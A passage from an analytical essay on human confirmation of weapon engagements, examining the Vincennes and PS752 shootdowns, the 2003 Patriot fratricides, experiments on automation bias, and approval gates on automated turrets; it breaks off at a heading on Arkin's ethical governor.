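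In a more recent scare, people were also in control throughout but acting on false information. During the 2026 Iran war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, according to a CNN report that Keating describes.

According to the American account, Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that "SI" (superintelligence), his term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*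 (Udinmwen, 2026).

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons might now be easier to reach than other kinds of arms control. American and Chinese security experts have proposed that their governments start with a problem the 2024 sentence doesn't address. In their scenario, described in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, and one government has minutes to work out whether the other has attacked.

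## USS Vincennes, 1988, and Flight PS752, 2020: when asking a superior failed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's captain had told his superior, an admiral in Bahrain, that he meant to fire, and the admiral had agreed. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, killing 176. By Iran's account, the operator tried to reach his command centre, got no reply and fired anyway.

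### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The US Navy was in the Gulf to protect tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the American frigate USS Stark. Commanders then revised the rules of engagement to make clear that a captain did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In the summer of 1988 Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that its air force shared with airlines, and American intelligence warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

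On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Its captain, Will Rogers, had asked permission to engage them too. The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, first had the crew check that the boats weren't leaving. The crew reported that they were closing in, and Less gave permission within two minutes. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas soon afterwards, 27 minutes late.

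The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, tracking computers and displays, recorded the flight on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, could therefore compare the tapes with what the crew remembered. His findings appear in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Times below are in Iranian time, and distances are in nautical miles.

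| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10.17 | 47 miles away, sending transponder code 6760 | Labelled the aircraft unknown and assumed hostile |
| 10.18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Questioned an Iranian patrol plane to the west, which answered |
| 10.19 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Sent the airliner a first radio warning |
| 10.20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still code 6760 | Announced an F-14 |
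| 10.21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Asked Less to agree to an attack; an officer called out "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft) |
| 10.22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire; some operators reported a descent |
| 10.23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reported a continuing descent; Rogers decided to fire |
| 10.24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles, which struck at 13,500 feet |

### How an airliner became a diving fighter

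A transponder answers a radar signal with a code. Code 6760 was of a type that any aircraft may send. At 10.20, however, the identification supervisor saw on a separate display a purely military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner never sent that code. The supervisor had selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, and his display kept reading signals from the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried its signal to the ship. Aegis never attached the code to the airliner's track, but an operator put the label "F-14" on the big screen.

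The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who was yelling by the end, although the readout at his console should have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that he was so sure he faced an attacking F-14 that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have called out the shrinking range and listeners mistook it for altitude.

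The officer who advised Rogers on air threats relayed the report that the aircraft was descending without looking at the readout in front of him. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers, who was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, relied on the officer in turn, and the big screens could not show him the aircraft's altitude.

The mistake kept spreading after the missiles hit. The ship reported to Less that it had shot down an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one crewman's memory of that figure to the falling wreckage, which passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck. In Washington, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. He had no more evidence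 for this than the crew did, but his position as the country's most senior officer gave the story authority. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared his statements with Fogarty's corrections.

### What the admiral could add

At 10.21 the air warfare officer told Less's headquarters that the Vincennes would fire on an approaching Iranian F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away, and asked whether Less agreed. He had already reported that the aircraft was ignoring warnings. Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first.

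Less gave Fogarty's team three reasons: the Vincennes had identified an F-14, the F-14 was heading for the ship, and he had told the ship to warn it. The first two came from the people who were asking him, and without a usable data link he could not see the track himself. Fogarty found that Less had relied on his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis. But Less received only the crew's mistaken account of what Aegis had recorded.

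His condition was sensible but achieved little. The airliner's pilots were busy climbing and probably weren't listening to the distress frequency. If they had been, they would have heard warnings to an "unidentified aircraft" with a certain course and speed, and might not have realised the warnings were meant for them. An attacker would probably have kept silent too, so silence was weak evidence either way, but Rogers counted it among his reasons to fire.

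Less could have got independent information from two sources. His operations office held an airline timetable, which his command had sent to its ships five days earlier. It listed Flight 655 as leaving at 9.50 on Sundays, and this was a Sunday. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was also tracking the aircraft. Two of its crew recalled identifying it at 10.21 as a "Haj" flight, the sailors' name for this regular service, and telling their tactical officer, who did not remember being told. By 10.23 the captain of the Sides had decided the aircraft was no threat. It wasn't coming close to his ship or emitting a fighter's radar signals, and earlier flights had passed without incident. He also considered what an F-14 could do against a ship.

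Less had under three minutes, and the captain of the Sides had an easier judgement to make because the aircraft wasn't flying at him. But the two crews reached opposite conclusions about the same airliner, so Less might have learned something by asking what the Sides could see.

The crew of the Vincennes correctly completed several of the five steps that confirmation requires. They asked, got through at once and gave the warnings Less wanted. The process failed at the step that required an informed answer. The officer's "possible COMAIR" was a reason to stop, and Rogers acknowledged it with a raised hand, but it does not appear among the facts that Less considered. Rogers may not have needed permission at all, since the rules made defending his ship his primary responsibility.

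Fogarty judged that Less, given what he knew, was correct to agree. That is fair to Less, but asking a superior is not much of a safeguard if he is correct to agree with whatever his subordinate tells him.

### Would Aegis have fired?

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been "pivotal". Crowe disagreed. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact that the crew assumed to be hostile, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and followed airline routes.

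A correctly working machine would have had the right altitude and code, so its decision would have depended on how it was programmed. If programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that left a military airfield, flew at the ship and ignored warnings, it would have killed the same 290 people. It would not have fired if programmed to hold fire at any aircraft climbing steadily along an airway. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. But Crowe gave little weight to the air corridor or the code, because an attacker could imitate an airliner.

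Past records could have misled a machine too. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A machine trained on those figures might classify almost any challenged aircraft as military. Crews presumably challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so the figures don't reflect how many airliners were flying in the area. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre in a single week that July.

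A smaller change, having Aegis send its track straight to Less, might have helped more. He would have seen the code 6760 and no military code, and could have asked where the F-14 identification came from.

### PS752: the question that did not get through

Hours before PS752 took off, Iran had launched missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected retaliation but left its airspace open to airliners. Iran raised its air defence alert at about four in the morning, which meant the military had to approve departures. The military approved PS752 at 6.10, according to World of Aviation.

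Iran's civil aviation investigators blamed a chain of errors that began when the crew of a mobile missile launcher failed to realign it with north after the Revolutionary Guards had recently moved it, Janes (2020) reported from the investigators' factual report of that July. AIN's *Iran says air defense system failings caused PS752 shootdown* (2020) put the resulting error at 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport to the south-east, but the operator's display showed it coming from the south-west, roughly the direction of Iraq, and he classified it as a threat.

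He tried to notify the air defence coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft. Recordings indicated that the centre never received the message. At 6:14:41 he fired "without receiving any response from the Coordination Centre", according to Iranian investigators quoted in OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors*.

The rule required the operator to contact the centre, verify the target and receive an order to fire. If he could not get through, he was not allowed to fire. By Iran's account, he tried to call, got no answer and fired anyway. He may have done so because a real missile heading for Tehran would have left him no time to try again, but the people who wrote the rule presumably knew of that risk when they prohibited firing without an order.

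When the Vincennes reached Less, he had no new information to offer. The centre that the Iranian operator failed to reach probably did, because it had cleared the flight. It might have recognised the "threat" and realised that the launcher was misaligned.

### What Iran has not explained

Iran's final report of March 2021 kept to this account. Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, and its ministers complained of "no hard facts or evidence" in the Government of Canada's *Canada confirms receipt of Iran’s Accident Investigation Final Report* (2021). In *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021), Kathy Fox and Natacha Van Themsche of Canada's Transportation Safety Board called the scenario plausible but said that Iran had supplied no evidence for it. Iran had not explained how the misalignment happened, how well trained the operator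 was, or why he and central command had failed to communicate. Iran's investigators held that military activities were outside the scope of a civil accident inquiry, and the Canadian board disagreed.

A Canadian Forensic Team examined the military side in more detail. In its *Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team judged Iran's explanation incomplete, though it found nothing to contradict a case of mistaken identity. It estimated that the launcher was misaligned by 105 degrees and thought someone should have noticed. This objection is strong because eight other aircraft had left Tehran since Iran launched its missiles. If the launcher was already misaligned, those aircraft would also have seemed to come from the wrong direction, and the operator should have had to ask his superiors about them.

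The communications failure is just as unclear. The Forensic Team found no evidence of jamming, but thought the network might have been overloaded or the staff too busy to handle incoming messages. Iran has not said where the coordination centre stood in the Revolutionary Guards' chain of command. *Command and Control Failures*, a part of the Canadian analysis, points out that Iran also has not shown that the military passed the civilian radar data to the missile unit or its immediate commanders. The operator's superiors may therefore have known less than Iran implies.

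An automated launcher with the same misaligned radar would have placed the airliner in the same wrong part of the sky as the crew did, and might well have classified it as a threat. But it would still have held fire if it physically could not launch without a command from the centre. The airliner was broadcasting its transponder data normally, so the launcher might also have caught the error if it had been designed to receive the airliner's position and compare it with its own radar, since the two were about 105 degrees apart.

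### Heller's ideal soldier

Both disasters support Heller's point that the ideal soldier whom critics compare with machines does not exist. He points out that people who are able to judge well do not always do so. He discusses a scenario from the campaign group Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller grants that a person is better than a machine at recognising play if the guns look real. But if the soldier is instead a terrified recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend killed, Heller argues, he is very likely to make a fatal mistake.

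He supports this with a large body of psychological research. In the most relevant experiment, naval air defence officers worked through six 18-minute simulated scenarios. They used radar emissions, airline timetables, replies to warnings and changes in height and speed to judge how threatening incoming aircraft were, a problem close to the one Rogers faced. The officers paid too little attention to how common each kind of aircraft was, and gave more weight to evidence that fitted their conclusions. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

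Other experiments that Heller cites support the same conclusion. Operators of Patriot air defence missiles made more mistakes when misleading information about an aircraft came early, because it affected how they interpreted everything they saw afterwards. Police officers whom researchers had made anxious shot surrendering suspects in about one case in five. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. This last result is directly relevant to confirmation, because the cadets had an obvious reason to query the order. He also finds little evidence that training removes such biases, especially in combat.

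The Vincennes is one of his examples. He cites a study that attributes the shootdown to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and this fits the way the F-14 label survived every later sign against it. He also cites it as a case of people trusting a machine too little. That fits less well. The air warfare officer didn't doubt Aegis; he trusted his colleagues and never looked. (People can also trust a machine too much, as Patriot crews did in 2003.)

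Heller concludes that before a battle, when people have time to think, they should choose lawful targets and certify that a weapon can attack them at least as well as soldiers could, then let it operate unsupervised.

### Human error is half of a comparison

The best reply is to accept nearly all of this evidence that people make many mistakes, but to point out that none of the experiments put a machine through the same test. Heller cites some evidence about machines, such as a commercial scanner that recognises certain weapons with nearly 95% certainty. But a machine's certainty is not the same as its accuracy, and identifying a rifle is easier than working out what its owner intends. Heller also predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. He may be right, but experiments showing that tired cadets make mistakes cannot establish this.

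Even a machine that makes fewer mistakes may not make the same ones. Suppose that an officer would wrongly fire on 10 airliners in 100 and a machine on 5. Replacing the officer would save five airliners. But if the rule were that both must agree before anyone fires, the result would depend on how far their mistakes overlap:

- If they never err on the same airliner, the pair fires on none.
- If their errors are independent, it fires on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one airliner in 200.
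- If the officer also errs whenever the machine does, it fires on 5 in 100, and he adds nothing.

The pair would also fail to fire on more real attackers, since either could veto a justified shot. These numbers are invented, but they show that a lower error rate alone doesn't justify removing the person.

On the Vincennes, the crew was wrong about the airliner's altitude and Aegis was right, so comparing the two could have exposed the mistake. At Tehran, the misaligned radar would have misled both a person and a machine, so only someone with a separate source of information could have helped. Identical machines would also share their mistakes. The captain of the Sides judged the airliner differently from Rogers, but two ships running the same faulty program might both have been ready to fire.

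PS752 also counts against Heller's remedy of settling everything beforehand. If Iran's account is right, the events that led to the shootdown began with a mistake in setting up the launcher, before the airliner appeared on its radar. Even if experts had certified the launcher as accurate the previous week, it would still have been misaligned once the crew moved it.

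## Patriot missiles, 2003, and experiments on trust in automated targeting

American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard. The Patriot crews acted on a computer's mistake, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who had overlooked correct readings from their computer. The crew that fired on the Tornado also had only about a minute to decide and a poor link to anyone they could have asked.

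### What automatic mode does

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, its computer classifies the object by how it flies, and the crew see the result as a symbol on a screen. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for over 35 years, explains its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it, so a human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is "on the loop".

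An operator can halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight. The crew can also put the launchers on standby, which prevents them from firing regardless of the computer's output. But Hawley complains that automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which a person can influence the computer's reasoning.

Engineers took that reasoning from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles were too fast for a person to manage each step of the interception, so crews switched to automatic. The army was very pleased with the results, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble.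 Years later, a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

Watts writes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a House of Lords inquiry, that the Phalanx gun on warships also needs no immediate human supervision in automatic mode. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, none of them new, among the systems that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions.

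### The Tornado

Patriot batteries in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. Its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's screen showed one coming straight at the crew. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. The Tornado didn't answer, and they fired.

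The RAF's board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the criteria were far too broad. The programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they could have used only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, though the Tornado might not have answered that either if its IFF had no power.

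The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of what was flying. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that a machine chose to fire. According to the board's summary, the crew launched the missile, so a person apparently made the final decision.

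The Patriot crew had about one minute. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

FlightGlobal adds that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which must have strengthened their trust in the system. It calls the operators newly trained, while the British board calls them fully trained. Both may be true if the army's full training was short. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

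That seems fair to the crew, since the rules let them fire in self-defence without asking and they had almost nothing to go on except the classification they were supposed to be checking. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) lists three things people need to control such a weapon: knowledge of how it picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, an understanding of the situation, and the capacity to scrutinise its decisions. By the British board's account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned too little about how the system worked and where it failed, and were badly short of the other two.

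Bode and Watts surveyed 28 air defence systems and concluded that human control over some targeting decisions has become effectively meaningless. But the cases they examine in detail are all failures, so they cannot show how often a supervising crew catches a mistake in time.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. According to Hawley, this safeguard led directly to the second shootdown.

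On 2 April the system showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, detected Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead.

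Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and decided that it was the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary did not explain how the batteries and the centre had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

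The two accounts disagree about whether the director meant to fire. Hawley's is probably closer to what happened, because he supplies the technical cause that the summary leaves out and later led the army's own study of how crews had worked with Patriot's automation. But he had been warning the army about automatic mode for a decade, so he had some reason to blame it for the shootdown.

In either version, the battalion's command post was involved before anyone fired, and it either shared the error or added one. The second battery's report may have added little evidence, since the same interference or software weakness could have misled both batteries, much as sunlight probably caused all five of the false missile detections in Petrov's case.

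An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. People are often slow to use their power to stop an attack, even when they have much more time. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down a friendly F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen (The War Zone, *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*). Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to investigators quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

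### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the interceptions succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles hurt anyone.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, or one in 20,500 flights, but these made up 18% of the 11 Patriot engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. How far a crew should trust an alarm depends on what else is in the sky, and this crew had trained for different conditions.

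The board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks but not to the conditions in Iraq, and recommended giving operators more control. It also sharply criticised the encrypted IFF, which had performed badly in exercises for years without anyone fixing it, and the links between air defence systems. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes mostly could not share what they detected, although people assumed they did. So even with a working line to headquarters, the crew that shot down the Tornado might not have got the information they needed.

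After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there was often too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile, and that the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. The Air Force still held engagement authority when he wrote in 2017.

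### Fifty seconds

A simple calculation shows why such permission may come too late. The figures are illustrative. A missile 40 km away that flies at 800 metres per second arrives in

40,000 ÷ 800 = 50 seconds.

Suppose the system needs 10 seconds to classify an incoming object, a call to headquarters takes 30 seconds, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the object. Done one after another, these steps take 55 seconds, so there is no time for the call if the object will strike sooner than that.

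| Situation | Seconds available | Seconds needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew call after classification | 50 | 10 + 30 + 15 = 55 | −5 |
| Crew call as soon as the radar detects the missile | 50 | 30 + 15 = 45 | 5 |
| Crew do not call | 50 | 10 + 15 = 25 | 25 |
| Radar detects the missile at 60 km; crew call after classification | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| Missile flies twice as fast; crew do not call | 25 | 25 | 0 |

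Calling headquarters earlier saves the ten seconds, but the person there then has less information because nobody has classified the object yet. A longer-range radar is better, because it gives everyone more time. Against the faster missile, even the crew has no time to think. The table also overstates the time available, because it assumes the interceptor can hit at the last possible instant and leaves no time for a second shot if the first one misses.

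Without a call, a human on the loop has 25 seconds to notice the symbol, look for evidence that it is wrong and press a button. Hawley doubts that people can do this reliably after hours in which nothing happens. An army general described the problem to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have been watching passively are slower to spot something abnormal and to take over.

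With the same invented figures, the crew that shot down the Tornado would have had barely enough time to call a superior for confirmation, since they had about 60 seconds. But they would have needed to want to call, and the radio relay would have needed to work the first time.

### The case for automatic fire

A battery that holds fire while it waits for an answer may be destroyed by a real missile, along with the people it is protecting. The risk is greater when several missiles arrive together, because the crew would need to make several calls. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks automatic fire is clearly necessary against such a saturation attack, when operators who insist on checking every shot could be overwhelmed.

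Shooting down a real missile also has few wider implications, because nobody is aboard it and whoever launched it has already attacked. A general's knowledge of politics adds little to the decision, which depends mainly on whether the object really is a missile. A computer with good data may be able to identify a missile as well as anyone.

One can work out roughly how sure it should be. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a missile, *M* the number of people it would kill, and *A* the number aboard if it is an aircraft. Firing costs fewer lives on average than holding fire when

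*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, or equivalently *p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*).

If the missile would kill 20 people and the aircraft is a two-seat jet, the threshold is 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. If the aircraft is an airliner with 290 people aboard, it is 290 ÷ 310, or about 94%. Both figures assume that the interceptor always hits, and they count only lives. Automatic fire is therefore much easier to justify on a warship far from any air route than beside a busy airport. A commander can close the airspace, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft or keep the system in semi-automatic mode until an attack begins, and a superior has time to confirm these decisions.

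Hawley complains that people made the decisions badly. US law and policy required "positive human control" of such systems, and in his experience officials thought "a warm body at the system's control station" met that requirement. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert, which they call an error of omission. Firing at the Tornado was an error of commission. People can also reject good advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

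In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 students to play a drone operator. To make the students take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, a student saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

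The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, students changed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy in those rounds was 53.8%, against 72.1% for their first answers. In a second experiment, 423 people online changed their minds 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. This was possible because there were only two answers, so when the robot disagreed with people who were usually right, it was usually wrong. Its human appearance made little difference, since people changed their minds 65.1% of the time when a plain machine with a text box disagreed with them.

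Holbrook and colleagues made the task hard enough to leave people unsure, and never told them whether they or the robot had been right. The online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, so it made some sense for them to defer to it. Their mistake was to believe in its greater ability without any evidence, even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible. They still showed some caution about killing, as they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

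People deferred much less often when they could check the answer themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

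Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's suggestion 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

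Cadets also switched more often when their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%), while testing made little difference to the public. The cadets' trust was well calibrated in that it depended on testing and hardly at all on whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

The paper's other main finding, that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1%), is harder to accept. According to the paper, the analysis counts only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis uses 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the first answer, and to count cadets who kept a correct answer as having rejected good advice.

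*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, also found people wary of machines. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and nobody with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But few people would admit to that, and Holbrook's students might well have given equally sensible reasons for their decisions.

### From simulated tasks to missile crews

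None of these experiments tested a trained crew operating a real weapon. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, so their 58% and 67% do not estimate how often a Patriot crew would defer to its system. The West Point participants were future officers, but they were volunteers from one course who answered a 12-minute survey. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in between. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%.

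Training is probably the most important difference, and it can make people either more or less likely to trust a machine too much. West Point teaches cadets about the limits of AI, which may be why they did better, although Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this. The Patriot crews were trained to trust the machine. If standing procedures told them to trust the computer more than was warranted, Kahn and colleagues would not call that automation bias, since the fault would lie with the organisation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that display design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

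The real task is harder in two respects. First, everyone in Holbrook's and Kahn's experiments saw the evidence and committed to an answer before learning the machine's. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the machine's answer first, as a symbol, and had no picture of the aircraft to compare it with. Second, a real system is right nearly all the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that has watched Patriot work perfectly for weeks is therefore likely to trust the system too much when it is wrong.

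After 2003 the army began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley welcomed this but thought the training was still too short, and reported similar mistakes whenever tests departed from the script. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, an approach that reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. This might work for a planned air strike, but a Patriot crew with 25 seconds would have to do most of that thinking before the missile appeared.

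## Designing a weapon that asks: approval gates, deferral rules and the off-switch game

A designer can build a request for confirmation into the weapon, so that asking doesn't depend on a tired crew thinking of it in time. One way is an approval gate, which blocks every attack until a person approves it. The other is a deferring system, which attacks by itself in some cases and refers the rest to a person, so it needs a rule for telling them apart. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and one of its clauses concerns seeking operator input.

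### A gun turret with a password

The Super aEgis II is a South Korean gun turret that can reportedly detect a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km at night. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to find people, warn them through a loudspeaker and shoot them without human help. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. DODAAM then gave the turret three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the first mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command to fire. DODAAM said all its customers had chosen this mode.

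This safeguard exists because customers were cautious, and a less cautious customer could buy the turret without it. An engineer told the journalist Simon Parkin, who visited the factory, that the company would advise against buying a turret without safeguards, but that "we develop to customer specification". Parkin's article survives as a blog repost, everthing24's *killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016).

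The gate has a safe default, because the gun stays locked if nobody answers, and it guarantees that a person is consulted before the turret fires. But that person is an operator, who may have no more authority than any other sentry and may see only what the cameras show. The turret detects people by heat and movement and cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, so the operator has to tell them apart. An older South Korean turret, the SGR-A1, reportedly needed both an operator and a commander, which is closer to seeking a superior's confirmation.

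Lawyers disagree about whether anyone could lawfully use such a turret in fully autonomous mode. SIPRI reports that some think its inability to recognise civilians makes this unlawful, while others think it could be lawful where civilians are unlikely to be present, such as in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas.

An approval gate requires the same confirmation every time, whether the person in view is an armed intruder or a lost child. That is tolerable at an airbase or a palace, where the turret has guarded the perimeter and intruders are presumably rare. An operator who approves hundreds of routine attacks a day would probably start approving them without looking.

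### Arkin's ethical governor
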